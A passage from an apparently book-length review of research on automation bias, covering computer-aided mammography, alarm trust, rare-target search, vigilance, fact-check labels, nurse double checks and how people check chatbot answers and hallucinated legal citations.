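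Alberdi and colleagues suggest two ways silence could have this effect. A reader who sees no marks may search the image less thoroughly and never notice the cancer. Or she may notice something doubtful but dismiss it because the computer did not mark it, thereby using a detection aid to make a diagnosis. A reanalysis of the British trial gives some support to the second explanation. When readers had been unsure about a healthy case without the aid, they tended to move towards the right answer with it, but they did not improve in this way on cancers.

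Readers had good reason to think an unmarked image was less likely to show cancer, because the computer marked so many harmless features, about two per case in one evaluation, that unmarked images were unusual. How much less likely depends on the share of cancers the computer misses. These readers had learned what to expect in the earlier trial, where it missed about three cancers in ten. In the new set it missed two in three, and nobody told them. Of the ten readers who answered a questionnaire afterwards, four thought the computer had missed the same share of cancers as before, and five found its marks more useful than before because fewer of them were distracting. The experiment therefore shows what can happen when an aid gets worse, for example because a clinic starts using it on a different group of patients, and its users don't notice.

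The reassurance also had a benefit, since readers with the aid recalled fewer healthy women. To see how the two effects might compare in ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, suppose that a clinic screens 10,000 women and the computer leaves 5 cancers and 3,000 healthy cases unmarked. If silence lowered recall by 25 points for those cancers and by 6 points for the healthy cases, as in the table, readers would miss about one more cancer and spare 180 women an unnecessary recall. People will disagree about whether this trade is worthwhile, but readers who thought the aid only helped them spot cancers would not know they were making it.

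### Acting on an alert and relying on its absence

Research on alarms separates two easily confused kinds of trust, compliance and reliance. *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) distinguished them, and *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* (Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler) defines them clearly. Compliance is the tendency to do what an alert calls for. Reliance, in this narrower sense, is the tendency to do nothing as long as there is no alert. A user who complies with a wrong alert makes a commission error, and one who relies on an alarm that has missed something makes an omission error.

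How much a person should comply with an alarm depends on how often it is right when it sounds, and how much she should rely on its silence depends on how often nothing is wrong when it is silent. Designers usually have to sacrifice some of one to improve the other when they set the alarm's threshold. Suppose a factory makes 1,000 batches of medicine, of which 20 are faulty. With a sensitive setting, the alarm sounds for 19 faulty batches and 181 good ones. Fewer than 10% of alarms are right, but only 1 of the 800 batches that don't set off the alarm is faulty. With a strict setting, it sounds for 12 faulty batches and 8 good ones. 60% of alarms are right, but 8 of the 980 batches that don't set it off are faulty. A worker should therefore be slower to throw away a flagged batch under the sensitive setting, and slower to ship an unflagged one unexamined under the strict setting.

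On this reasoning, false alarms should reduce compliance and missed events should reduce reliance. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues tested this in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* by recording where people looked while they flew a simulated drone. Some had no aid, some had a perfect one, and others had one that was right only 60% of the time and whose errors were mostly false alerts or mostly misses. The results broadly fitted the distinction.

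But the separation is not complete. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, found that misses reduced only reliance, whereas false alarms reduced both reliance and compliance. Strictly speaking, it is a mistake to rely less on an alarm because of its false alarms, since an alarm that sounds too readily is unlikely to miss much. People may do so because they come to think of the alarm as generally bad. They also notice a false alarm as soon as they investigate it, while a missed event may go unnoticed.

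Computer-aided detection (CAD) seems to be an exception to the pattern that false alarms make people trust an aid's silence less. It produced many false marks, yet radiologists apparently still relied on it when it marked nothing. The difference may be that a radiologist can dismiss a false mark in a second or two, whereas a false alarm in a control room interrupts whatever the operator is doing. If so, false alarms reduce trust in an aid's silence mainly when they are a nuisance.

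### Headlines without a warning label

Readers can draw the same inference from labels on news. When fact-checkers label some false headlines, readers may assume that the others have been checked and passed, although most were never checked. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues (2020) called this the "implied truth effect". In their first experiment, with 5,271 people, warning labels made the labelled headlines less believable and the unlabelled false ones slightly more believable than they were to people who saw no labels.

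A second experiment asked 1,568 people which headlines they would consider sharing. Without labels, they would have shared 29.8% of the false headlines. When some had labels, the figure fell to 16.1% for those and rose to 36.2% for false headlines without one. With these figures, labelling reduces the sharing of false headlines overall only if the fact-checkers reach about a third of them. (This assumes that the reassurance stays the same however many headlines have labels. A careful reader should feel less reassured when labels are rare, because a missing label then means less.)

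Pennycook and colleagues also labelled some true headlines as true. This made it clear that nobody had checked the unlabelled headlines, and the effect disappeared. The result suggests that readers had been reasoning about what a missing label meant, not just comparing the unlabelled headlines with worse ones.

Katherine Clayton and colleagues did not find the effect in a study also published in 2020. Putting "Disputed" or "Rated false" on some headlines made no difference to how accurate people thought the unlabelled ones were. The two results may be compatible, because an effect as small as the one on belief in Pennycook's first experiment is easy to miss. But it would be unwise to expect a large effect from labels on a real news feed, where people scroll quickly and may not think about why a headline has no label.

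### Whether missing advice or wrong advice does more harm

In 2015 Christopher Wickens, Benjamin Clegg and colleagues compared the two kinds of failure. Participants ran a simulated process-control system and diagnosed its faults. Some used an aid that worked perfectly for several trials, then gave either no advice or wrong advice. Others never had an aid. Both failures made people slower and less accurate, but wrong advice reduced accuracy much more. When the advice was missing, people mostly took longer and still often found the answer.

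Skitka's students also did worse with wrong messages than with missing ones, with error rates of 65% and 41%. But in the spacecraft simulation by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, the two failures were about equally harmful for people without special training.

Whether the user knows that something is missing may explain why these results seem to conflict. Someone who has to diagnose a fault and gets no advice can see that she must do the work herself, but someone watching a quiet alarm panel can't tell from the panel whether the system is healthy or the alarm has missed a fault. The experiment by Wickens, Clegg and colleagues probably applies more to the first situation, so it does not show that silent failures are generally less harmful.

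### Clinicians with newer imaging AI

Wrong advice still misleads radiologists, even though they now use AI systems very different from the CAD of 2004 and know more about how such systems fail. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. Part of each gap exists because correct suggestions helped, not because wrong ones did harm. An AI system that was wrong three times in ten would also be a poor product, and its users might soon learn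 to distrust it.

The more recent *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found a clearer benefit from experience. Nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers called only 23% of the scans unremarkable, down from 63% without AI. The share fell from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% among very experienced readers. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, so the unchanged figure does not prove that very experienced readers are immune.

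Incorrect AI feedback can reduce accuracy less than correct feedback improves it. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching* reports that people reading X-rays became 13.4 points more accurate after correct AI feedback and 4.8 points less accurate after incorrect feedback. Students gained about as much as the whole group from correct feedback but lost twice as much, 9.6 points, from incorrect feedback. This fits the experiments on knowledge and doubt, since students have less knowledge to check the AI's answer against.

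*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared second readers' decisions when the first opinion came from AI and when it came from a person. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds that the second reader reached the right decision were about twice as high if that opinion had come from AI. This result counts against the idea that clinicians defer to machines as authorities. Final accuracy was still lower with AI, at 80.8% compared with 85.0%, because the AI wrongly suspected cancer more often.

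Recent evidence about silence is scarcer. Karraz and Shahin (2026), in *MDEF-AI*, propose the name "AI Omission Trust" for treating the absence of an AI alert as reassurance, whatever the system's miss rate. Omission errors have been part of automation bias from the beginning, and Alberdi and colleagues studied the problem in 2004, so the paper goes too far in claiming that the problem is distinct from automation bias and that researchers have almost entirely overlooked it. The proposal is also untested. But they make a good practical point about incident reports. If a radiologist follows a wrong alert, the hospital has a record of it, but if she misses a cancer that the AI also missed, the report may describe only her mistake. Hospitals can therefore easily underestimate how often silence misleads people.

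Some evidence suggests that radiologists can resist being misled by a silent or mistaken aid. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* looked at 86 instances in which at least five radiologists disagreed with the AI, and found that the radiologists were right in 76 of them. In 52 of those 76, the AI had missed a fracture, so the radiologists did not always take its silence as an all-clear. However, because the 86 instances include only those in which most of the radiologists disagreed with the AI, they would leave out any missed fracture where the AI's silence reassured most of the group.

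To find out whether the result for unmarked cancers holds for current systems, researchers would have to show clinicians many abnormalities that the AI has missed and compare their decisions with those of similar clinicians working without it. Many studies leave such cases out. For example, *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* tested doctors looking for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, but used only images that the AI had read correctly, and states that it therefore cannot measure automation bias. The older findings on wrong advice have held up, especially for less experienced clinicians, but it is not yet known whether the silence of a modern system misleads radiologists as much as the silence of CAD did.

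## Why people who do check still miss errors

People sometimes follow a mistaken aid even after looking at all the evidence against it, as a few students did in the spacecraft simulation. Someone who checks can look at the evidence without taking it in, stop searching too soon because errors are rare, or lose concentration after watching for a long time. Even a careful checker can be misled if the evidence is poor or depends on the claim she is checking.

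### Looking without seeing

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, used the same simulated life-support system with 56 engineering students. Fourteen had to diagnose the faults without help, and 42 had an aid that named each fault. The aid got 18 faults right and the next one wrong. Thirteen of the 14 students without the aid diagnosed that fault correctly, but 18 of the 42 with it (43%) followed the wrong diagnosis.

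While the aid was right, the students who had it checked it quite thoroughly, opening about 93% of the readings needed to confirm its diagnoses. Over time they stopped opening readings that were useful but not essential, which is a sensible way to save effort. Their checks were 98% complete when two readings were enough, and 91% complete when they also had to operate the controls and watch what happened. When the aid finally made a mistake, 11 of the 18 students who followed it had opened everything they needed to see that it was wrong.

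The time students spent on each reading suggests why some missed the aid's mistake. While the aid was right, students who would later catch the mistake and those who would miss it spent about the same time on each reading. When the diagnosis was wrong, those who caught the mistake slowed down sharply, while the others kept their usual pace. Manzey and colleagues think the second group still opened the readings, as they had learned to do in training, but no longer paid attention to them. The times alone can't establish this, because a student who saw the contradiction and immediately dismissed it would also have been quick.

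A second experiment, with 88 students, therefore tested what they had taken in from the readings. As soon as a student accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis, the simulation stopped and the experimenters asked what the readings had shown. Eleven students had accepted it, and nine of them had never seen the aid get a diagnosis wrong. Six of the 11 had not opened all the necessary readings, and only one of the other five could correctly report what the readings showed. Three of the remaining four said that the nitrogen flow had been at its standard level, as it would have been if the aid had been right, but it had been much lower.

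By comparison, of the 77 students who caught the mistake, only four could not recall all the readings they needed. Five students are too few to show how common this failure is. They may also have read the flow correctly and misremembered it moments later, just as the airline pilots recalled signs of a fire that were never there. In either case, the reading did not affect their decision.

Duley and colleagues found something similar in 1997 with a flight simulation like the one Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh used. They laid the engine gauges over the steering task, so anyone steering was also looking straight at the gauges. People still missed failures when an automated routine was monitoring the engines. Manzey and colleagues also cite a study in which pilots looked at the display showing the autopilot's mode but acted as though it were in a different mode. Psychologists call this inattentional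 blindness: people can look directly at something and not notice it because their attention is elsewhere.

The result is a problem for anyone who measures checking by what people open, click or sign, because the 11 students in the first experiment would have received a perfect score on that measure.

### When errors are rare

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for a tool in images of overlapping, half-transparent objects, similar to X-rays of luggage. They varied the share of images that contained a tool but kept the images equally difficult.

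| Images containing a tool | Tools missed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 7% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 1% | 30% |

Much of this low-prevalence effect comes from a stricter standard for saying "yes". Suppose an airport screener sees a dark shape that is four times as common in bags with a knife as in bags without one. If half of all bags contain a knife, the odds are 4 to 1 that this one does. If only one bag in a hundred does, the odds are 4 to 99, a chance of about 4%. At those odds the shape no longer justifies a "yes", and the screener will need to see something much more like a knife before she stops a bag.

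When targets are rare, correct detections and false alarms both typically fall, according to *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026). A stricter standard for reporting a target would explain both declines. If people had simply become worse at telling knives from hairdryers, false alarms would not fall.

If the screener says "no" to the doubtful shape, she will be right 96% of the time, so "no" is a good policy if all mistakes are equally bad. But missing a knife is worse than searching a harmless bag. The odds that the shape is a knife are 4 to 99, so she should stop the bag if a missed knife is more than about 25 times as bad as an unnecessary search. A screener who tries to be right as often as possible will let through bags she ought to open.

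People also stop looking sooner when targets are rare. *How one block of trials influences the next* attributes the effect largely to a change of standard, but also to people giving up the search more quickly when they haven't found anything. Eye-tracking studies reviewed in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* show that people look directly at fewer objects in each image as targets become rarer. Asking screeners to lower their standard would not help them catch threats they never looked at.

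Some misses in the laboratory are slips of the hand. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, people can get into the habit of answering "no" so quickly that they do it even when a target is there. They catch some of these mistakes if they can correct their last answer. But Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe reported in 2009 that people given this option still missed many rare targets in images resembling X-rays of bags.

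The effect also occurs among professionals. In a 2013 study, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a breast-screening clinic's ordinary work over several months, so that cancers stayed rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. When radiologists read the same cases in a separate session in which half had cancer, they missed 12%. Rarity may not explain the whole difference, because the radiologists in the separate session knew that no woman would be called back for needless tests, which could have made them readier to report cancer. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* adds that US airport screeners are also susceptible, and that drivers are less likely to notice hazards when hazards are rare.

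A particular kind of target can be much rarer than targets overall. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players searched luggage for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The psychologist Stephen Mitroff points out that up to one mammogram in a hundred shows cancer, but any particular sign of cancer may be ten times rarer. Players also had less practice at recognising the rarest items, so their expectations are probably not the only reason they missed them.

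People don't always miss more targets when targets are rare. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no such increase, even among novices, possibly because the task was fairly easy. Rarity can even loosen people's standards. In 2018 David Levari and colleagues showed people a long series of dots and asked whether each was blue. As blue dots became rarer, people began to call purplish dots blue. In 2021 Levari, Wolfe and others reported that people became stricter as targets became rare if they were told after each answer whether it was right, and more lenient if they were not.

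Researchers are still working out how far this explanation goes. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) pooled earlier experiments to examine it in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. The question matters for everyday checking because people who check facts or figures rarely learn what they have missed. Based on the 2021 result, they should become more lenient. But radiologists, who also seldom get immediate feedback, missed more cancers when cancer was rare. Perhaps the effect of stopping the search too soon outweighs any leniency.

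Nearly all of this research uses pictures, so it gives only a rough idea of what happens when people check written claims. If the same miss rates applied, a person who checked 1,000 claims from a source with a 10% error rate would miss 16 of the 100 errors. With a 1% error rate, she would miss 3 of the 10. The second source has 90% fewer errors, but the number she misses would fall by only about 80%.

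### Long watches

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long a radar operator could search for submarines before he began to miss them. The psychologist Norman Mackworth built a test to find out, and published it in 1948. A pointer moved round a blank clock face one small step a second, and occasionally jumped two steps at once. Watchers had to press a key when they saw a double jump. In a two-hour session, they missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half-hour and about 26% in the second. After that, they did only slightly worse.

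Psychologists have since found this decline, called the vigilance decrement, in many other tasks and workplaces. A review cited by Sharpe and colleagues found that performance fell within 5 to 15 minutes in military, hospital, nuclear, air traffic control and lifeguarding work.

Researchers still disagree about why monitoring gets worse over time. According to resource theory, monitoring is hard work and uses up attention faster than the mind can restore it, so more demanding tasks should produce a faster decline. Other researchers blame monotony. Gouraud and colleagues note that theories of monitoring as hard work do not explain why pilots' minds wander more when automation leaves them less to do. Thomson and colleagues combine the two ideas in their resource-control account. They think people have as much attention at the end of a watch as at the beginning, but gradually lose the ability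 to keep it on the task, so more of it goes to daydreaming. Another theory is that the decline comes from falling alertness, which would explain why caffeine helps.

Sharpe and colleagues suspect there may be a fixed biological limit. They note that caffeine and the drug modafinil reduce the decline without abolishing it, and that even experienced meditators, who practise controlling their attention, eventually get worse. They also argue that if better mental strategies could reliably prevent the decline, as the resource-control account suggests, decades of workplace research would look different. This argument is weak because the research would look the same if such strategies worked but few workers had learned them. Sharpe and colleagues accept that the question is open and that motivation has a modest effect. In Mackworth's experiments, a telephone message urging people to do better restored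 their performance for a while, which is hard to reconcile with a limit that people reach after half an hour.

Part of the decline may come from changing expectations rather than failing attention. In the 1960s, Colquhoun and Baddeley found that the decline was steeper among people who had practised with many more signals than appeared in the test. They began the test expecting frequent signals, discovered that they were rare, and presumably became stricter about what they reported. That would be the low-prevalence effect again, developing gradually over the session.

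The best design for a monitoring job depends on which theory is right. If attention runs out, the job should be easier, but if people get bored, it should give them more to do. All the theories predict that people will catch fewer problems in their second hour than in their first ten minutes, and most predict that rest will help. Mackworth found that people who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour off kept up their initial performance.

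Checking a document is different from watching for a brief signal, though. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that vigilance experiments use signals that disappear, whereas a medical image stays in view until the reader moves on. Someone comparing a report with its sources can likewise reread a line, so if her attention lapses, she has a second chance to see what she missed.

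### Online searches that support false news

Kevin Aslett and colleagues reported in 2024 that searching online to evaluate false news articles made people more likely to believe them, even though media literacy courses recommend searching as a way to check claims. The effect appeared in all five of their experiments. In the first, about 3,000 Americans judged articles published within the previous two days, and professional fact-checkers independently decided which were true. Participants encouraged to search were 19% more likely than the others to rate a false article as true (a relative increase, not 19 percentage points). Searching also increased belief in false articles that were several months old.

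Aslett and colleagues recorded people's searches in one experiment to find out why searching increased belief in false articles. The increase was concentrated among people whose searches returned low-quality sites. The search results depended partly on the words people typed. About three quarters of searches for a false article's headline or web address returned at least one unreliable news site near the top, compared with about a fifth of other searches. One article claimed that the United States faced an "engineered famine". A search for that phrase mostly finds pages by people who believe the claim, because a reporter writing about food supplies would have no reason to use the phrase.

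Researchers use the term "data void" for a subject on which a search engine finds little except unreliable material. The person searching thinks she is consulting independent evidence, but she may be reading copies of the same story, or other articles by people who share its assumptions. This explanation is plausible, but the experimenters did not control which results people saw, so people who got poor results may also have differed in other ways, such as how well they judged websites.

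Searching also made people more likely to believe true articles from low-quality sources, while the results for true articles from mainstream sources were inconsistent. People who found the same story on other pages seem to have taken this as confirmation, whether or not the story was true.

Pages that support a story can be weak evidence that it is true. Suppose a search finds supporting pages for 90% of true stories and 70% of false ones. A reader who starts out thinking a story is as likely to be true as false should then raise her estimate from 50% to about 56%. If she feels almost certain after reading three pages that agree, the search has made her overconfident.

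### Second checks by another person

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain drugs before giving them to a patient. In a 2021 study by Johanna Westbrook and colleagues, observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. A reviewer who did not know how the nurses had checked each dose compared it with the patient's records. The rules required a double check for 3,563 of the doses. The second nurse worked independently for only 36 of these (1%). For 3,296 (93%), the first nurse told the second something that could influence her, as when someone holds up a syringe and says, "Five milligrams of morphine, all right?" For the remaining 231, the nurses did not complete the double check or did not do one at all.

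Errors were about equally common whether or not nurses had done the required double check. When double checks were optional, the odds of an error were 29% lower if nurses chose to do one. Nurses may have been more attentive when they had decided that a dose needed a second look, but careful nurses may also be more likely to ask for one. The study included only 36 independent checks, too few to tell much about how well they work, but it shows that a hospital can require double checks for years and rarely get an independent one.

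Double-checking did better in a smaller experiment by Douglass and colleagues (2018), which randomly assigned 43 pairs of nurses to use a single or a double check while treating a simulated patient. Single checks missed a dose that was wrong for the patient's weight 91% of the time, and double checks still missed it 67% of the time. That difference could easily be due to chance in so small a study. Single checks missed a wrong drug vial 46% of the time, while double checks always caught it. Koyama and colleagues (2020) reviewed 13 studies of double-checking and concluded that there was not enough evidence to say that it reduces medication errors.

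Other pairs have done no better than individuals. Skitka's pairs of students missed as many events as students flying alone, and *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an experiment in which pairs searching for rare targets found no more of them than people searching alone.

Two people may miss the same errors even when they do not influence each other, because some errors are hard for anyone to see. Suppose a ward makes 100 errors. No nurse would notice 20 of them, for instance because the reference table is wrong, and each nurse misses one in eight of the other 80. A single nurse then misses 30 errors. A second nurse rechecking everything catches about 9 of those, leaving 21. If the two nurses' misses were unrelated, the second nurse would miss only 30% of the 30, leaving 9.

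People who check twice sometimes miss the same thing both times. *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* reports an experiment in which people searched the same displays on two occasions. In displays with two different kinds of target, they missed the same kind both times in 12.8% of cases, compared with 6.8% expected by chance. In other displays, repeated misses were no more common than chance would predict. A second look catches errors missed through a momentary lapse, but it helps much less with errors that are hard to see. Someone using different evidence has a better chance of catching those. For example, a nurse who recalculates a dose from the patient's weight can find a mistake in the reference table that a colleague reading the same table cannot.

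## Checking text written by AI

A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and other chatbots, writes by predicting which words are likely to come next. Its developers train it on an enormous amount of human writing, so its answers usually have the grammar, tone and layout of competent work, even when they are wrong. A reader who checks only when something looks wrong may therefore miss errors. If she asks the chatbot for its sources, it generates that reply in the same way, so the sources can be wrong too.

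### Why exact details prove less

A person who gives an exact reference has usually had the source in front of her. Few people remember page numbers, and making them up takes some effort and a willingness to deceive. Someone who hasn't looked a thing up tends to be vague ("there was a case like this in the nineties"), and readers can take that as a warning sign. A language model can produce an exact reference as easily as a vague one. The legal scholar Damien Charlotin, who collects court decisions about AI errors, explains in The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) that legal citations always have the same format. A model can therefore fill in that format with a case that never took place.

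The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury claim against an airline that a New York court handled in 2023. The claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT for research and, according to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, cited at least six decisions that did not exist, complete with quotations. One was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. The Fifth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, later noted that the brief had named one of the court's own judges as a member of the panel in that case. Anyone who looked up the reference would have found a different case.

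People who are hurried or don't know their subject well often make several kinds of mistake at once, so a misspelled name or a gap in the argument can alert a reader to a wrong figure nearby. Language models rarely misspell names, so careful presentation is a weaker sign of careful research in their text. Human errors can also lack warning signs, since an honest author who copies a wrong date from a bad source will write it as smoothly as a correct one.

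AI text can contain warning signs. Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026), in *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, watched academic researchers use chatbots for their own work. One became suspicious because a summary did not sound like the people who wrote the paper, and another because the chatbot had merged two items in a list. Both compared the answer with something they knew about the original, so a reader who had never seen it would probably have noticed nothing.

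How much this matters depends on how often the models are wrong, which varies with the task and changes quickly. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues that found error rates of 17% to 33% in AI tools for legal research, even though these tools retrieve real documents before they answer. Models have improved since then, so those rates may be too high for current tools.

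### An assistant that was secretly right or wrong

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested how well people can tell a chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones by controlling which answers were wrong. They ran three preregistered experiments with 1,372 participants in total. Participants answered seven questions like the bat-and-ball problem, in which a tempting wrong answer comes quickly to mind. Most could consult an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o in a window beside the question. Hidden instructions made the assistant give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short explanation. It sounded confident even when it was wrong, and participants were free to ignore it.

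The first experiment tested 359 people in a laboratory. The 121 without an assistant answered 45.8% of the questions correctly. The other 238 answered 71.0% correctly when the assistant was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. These figures include questions for which they never opened the chat, since they consulted the assistant only about half the time. When they did consult it, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

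The second share divided by the first is 0.86, where 1 would mean that people accepted wrong and right answers equally often. The same ratio for lie detection is 0.84, so these participants were about as bad at recognising the assistant's errors as people are at recognising liars. Half of the assistant's answers were wrong, as were about 46% of the answers people accepted.

| Experiment and condition | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Ratio |
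|---|---|---|---|
| First | 92.7% | 79.8% | 0.86 |
| Second, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 0.93 |
| Second, 30 seconds a question | 67.4% | 72.3% | 1.07 |
| Third, no payment or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 0.91 |
| Third, payment and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 0.63 |

In the second experiment, 485 people had the assistant for every question except one, and about half of them had only 30 seconds to answer each question. Without the assistant, the time limit cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. People who used the assistant at least twice lost fewer percentage points. Their accuracy fell from 80.0% to 71.3% when it was right, and from 20.4% to 12.1% when it was wrong. Under the time limit, people who used the assistant did more than twice as well as those without it when it was right, and much worse when it was wrong. People chose whether to use it, though, so the users may have differed from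 the others. The results suggest that people in a hurry followed wrong answers more readily than right ones, but the change from the untimed group was small enough to be due to chance.

The third experiment tested whether payment and feedback would make people more careful. About half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after every question whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the assistant's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the group without payment or feedback. They also followed its right answers slightly more often. They must therefore have become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, because general suspicion of the assistant would have made them reject more of its right answers too.

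But even these participants followed more than half of the wrong answers. They got 45.5% of the questions right when the assistant was wrong, while people with the same payment and feedback but no assistant got 64.2% right. The experiment also combined payment with feedback, so we can't tell which of them helped. Outside the laboratory, people who ask a chatbot a question may have good reason to want the right answer, but they seldom find out within seconds whether they got it.

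The assistant also made people more confident. In the first experiment, participants who had it rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for those who did not, although half of its answers were wrong. In the third experiment, which recorded confidence for each question, people were about as sure of their answers when the assistant was wrong as when it was right. Still, the answers they felt surer of were somewhat more likely to be correct.

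When Shaw and Nave pooled all three experiments, they found that participants who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. Those who enjoyed difficult thinking or scored higher on a two-minute intelligence test were less likely to follow them.

### What the puzzles leave out

Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI system's answer with hardly any scrutiny. Across the three experiments, when participants consulted the assistant and it was wrong, they gave its answer 73.2% of the time. Shaw and Nave classify all of these answers as surrender, but a participant who worked on the problem, reached the wrong answer of ten cents on her own, and then saw the assistant agree would be counted the same way. Dekker's complaint about the word "complacency" applies here too, because the label describes a state of mind that the researchers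 inferred from the answer.

Participants like that may have been common, because the assistant always made the mistake that people tend to make anyway. Without any assistant, people in the first experiment got 54% of the questions wrong. So although people followed 80% of the assistant's wrong answers, its influence was much smaller than that figure suggests. A wrong assistant lowered accuracy by about 14 points across all the questions, or by about 27 points when people consulted it, assuming it made no difference when they ignored it. That is still a large effect, but people might do better with errors that clash with their first thought.

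Participants also had no ordinary way to check an answer. The online participants had instructions not to use outside help, and a puzzle about a bat and a ball has no source to look up. They could only work out the answer themselves, which takes the same skill as answering the question. The experiments therefore measure how often people rethink an answer, but not how often they would open a second source if one were available, or what they would do with an answer that mattered to them.

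People had some reason to use the assistant. In the first experiment, those who had it got about 51% of the questions right on average, slightly more than those without it, although it was wrong half of the time. On these figures, people would do as well with an assistant that was right on only 36% of such questions as with none. Shaw and Nave accept that relying on a better system can be rational. But people followed the wrong answers nearly as readily as the right ones, so whether the assistant helped or harmed them depended on how accurate it was, which they could not tell.

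None of the three experiments included a human adviser, so they can't show whether people defer to AI in particular. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes a study from February 2026 that made this comparison. Participants classified images with advice that was right half the time, and the researchers told some of them the advice came from AI and others that it came from people. Among those who thought it came from AI, people with a favourable view of the technology did worse than those with a less favourable one. Participants who thought the advice was human showed no such difference. This suggests that a favourable view of AI can make someone less critical of a particular answer, though people who like AI may differ from others in ways the researchers did not measure.

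The same article reports a simulation of drone warfare in which participants decided whether the people in an image were civilians or enemy fighters. Their first judgements were mostly accurate. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random, and participants changed their minds in most cases where it disagreed. The result is harder to explain by a tempting wrong answer, because participants had their own evidence and had already reached a view. However, the robot was judging an image, and the simulation did not test how people check written text.

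### Sixteen researchers at work

Visani Scozzi and colleagues studied people who could check as they normally would. Their 16 participants were doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in fields from law to psychology. Each brought a task they had already planned to do with a chatbot, such as finding literature or summarising a paper. They worked for half an hour while sharing their screens and thinking aloud, then answered interview questions. Beforehand they knew only that the study was about how people look for information, so they had no special reason to check more than usual.

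Researchers most often became suspicious because of what they already knew, as would be expected from the experiments by Richter and colleagues. Those who knew a subject well noticed small discrepancies and went to the source, whereas those who were new to it often did not check at all. One newcomer saw a method she did not recognise and remarked, "I have never heard of this. So this is, I guess, useful." But familiarity could also reassure people. Another researcher accepted a suggestion because she knew the concept and the scholar behind it, although a model can easily attribute a claim to a well-known scholar who never made it.

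References had opposite effects on different people. One participant saw a list of them in proper academic format and said she liked the look of it. Another had come across "phantom references" before and no longer trusted the format. She seems to have learned from this to doubt a chatbot's references in general.

Some decisions to skip a check were more sensible than others. Because ChatGPT had given one researcher inaccurate quotations before, the researcher looked up the second of four quotations in a new answer. That quotation combined parts of two separate sentences from the same paragraph. The researcher counted it as correct and did not check the other three. Strictly speaking, it was inaccurate, and even a perfect quotation would have been weak evidence that the others were accurate.

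Six participants put off checking until they needed the information for their own writing. This saves effort on claims they will never use, but it works only if they remember which claims they haven't checked, and Visani Scozzi and colleagues warn that the later check may never happen. Six noticed inaccuracies and accepted the answer anyway. One saw that a summary had named the wrong version of an AI model and decided that it made no difference for her purposes. She may well have been right, but the error was also some reason to doubt the parts of the summary she didn't know about.

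The chatbots' answers also seemed more relevant than they were, because they often began by rephrasing the question. When one researcher asked about people with a particular impairment, the answer mentioned that impairment at the start but then discussed blind people. In other cases, the listed papers had relevant titles but did not support the claim. Several participants first suspected their own wording and reread what they had typed. They had to compare the whole answer with the question to see that the chatbot was at fault.

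When participants did check, the method often let them down:

- One asked a chatbot for sources three times and received invented references in a correct academic style.
- Others searched a paper for the exact words of a claim and found nothing, because the chatbot had rephrased it.
- One put the same question to two chatbots and took comfort in their agreement, although models trained on similar text can make similar mistakes.
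- One rejected a paper because a research tool had wrongly labelled it a systematic review.

The last of these errors is especially hard to discover. Someone who uses a false claim may hear about it from a reader, but nobody is likely to tell her that she should have read a paper she threw out.

Nine of the 16 people said they did not trust language models but used them because they found them useful. They could not tell from this general distrust which sentence to check. Asking them in a survey whether they trusted chatbots would have measured their skepticism rather than how much they verified, and would have made them sound more careful than they sometimes were.

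Visani Scozzi and colleagues acknowledge that thinking aloud reveals only the decisions people are aware of. A participant who read a false sentence without suspecting it would have had nothing to say about it. The study is good evidence of what prompts people to check, but it can't show how many errors they failed to notice. The sixteen volunteers may also have checked more than they would have alone, because a researcher was watching.

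### Invented cases in court filings

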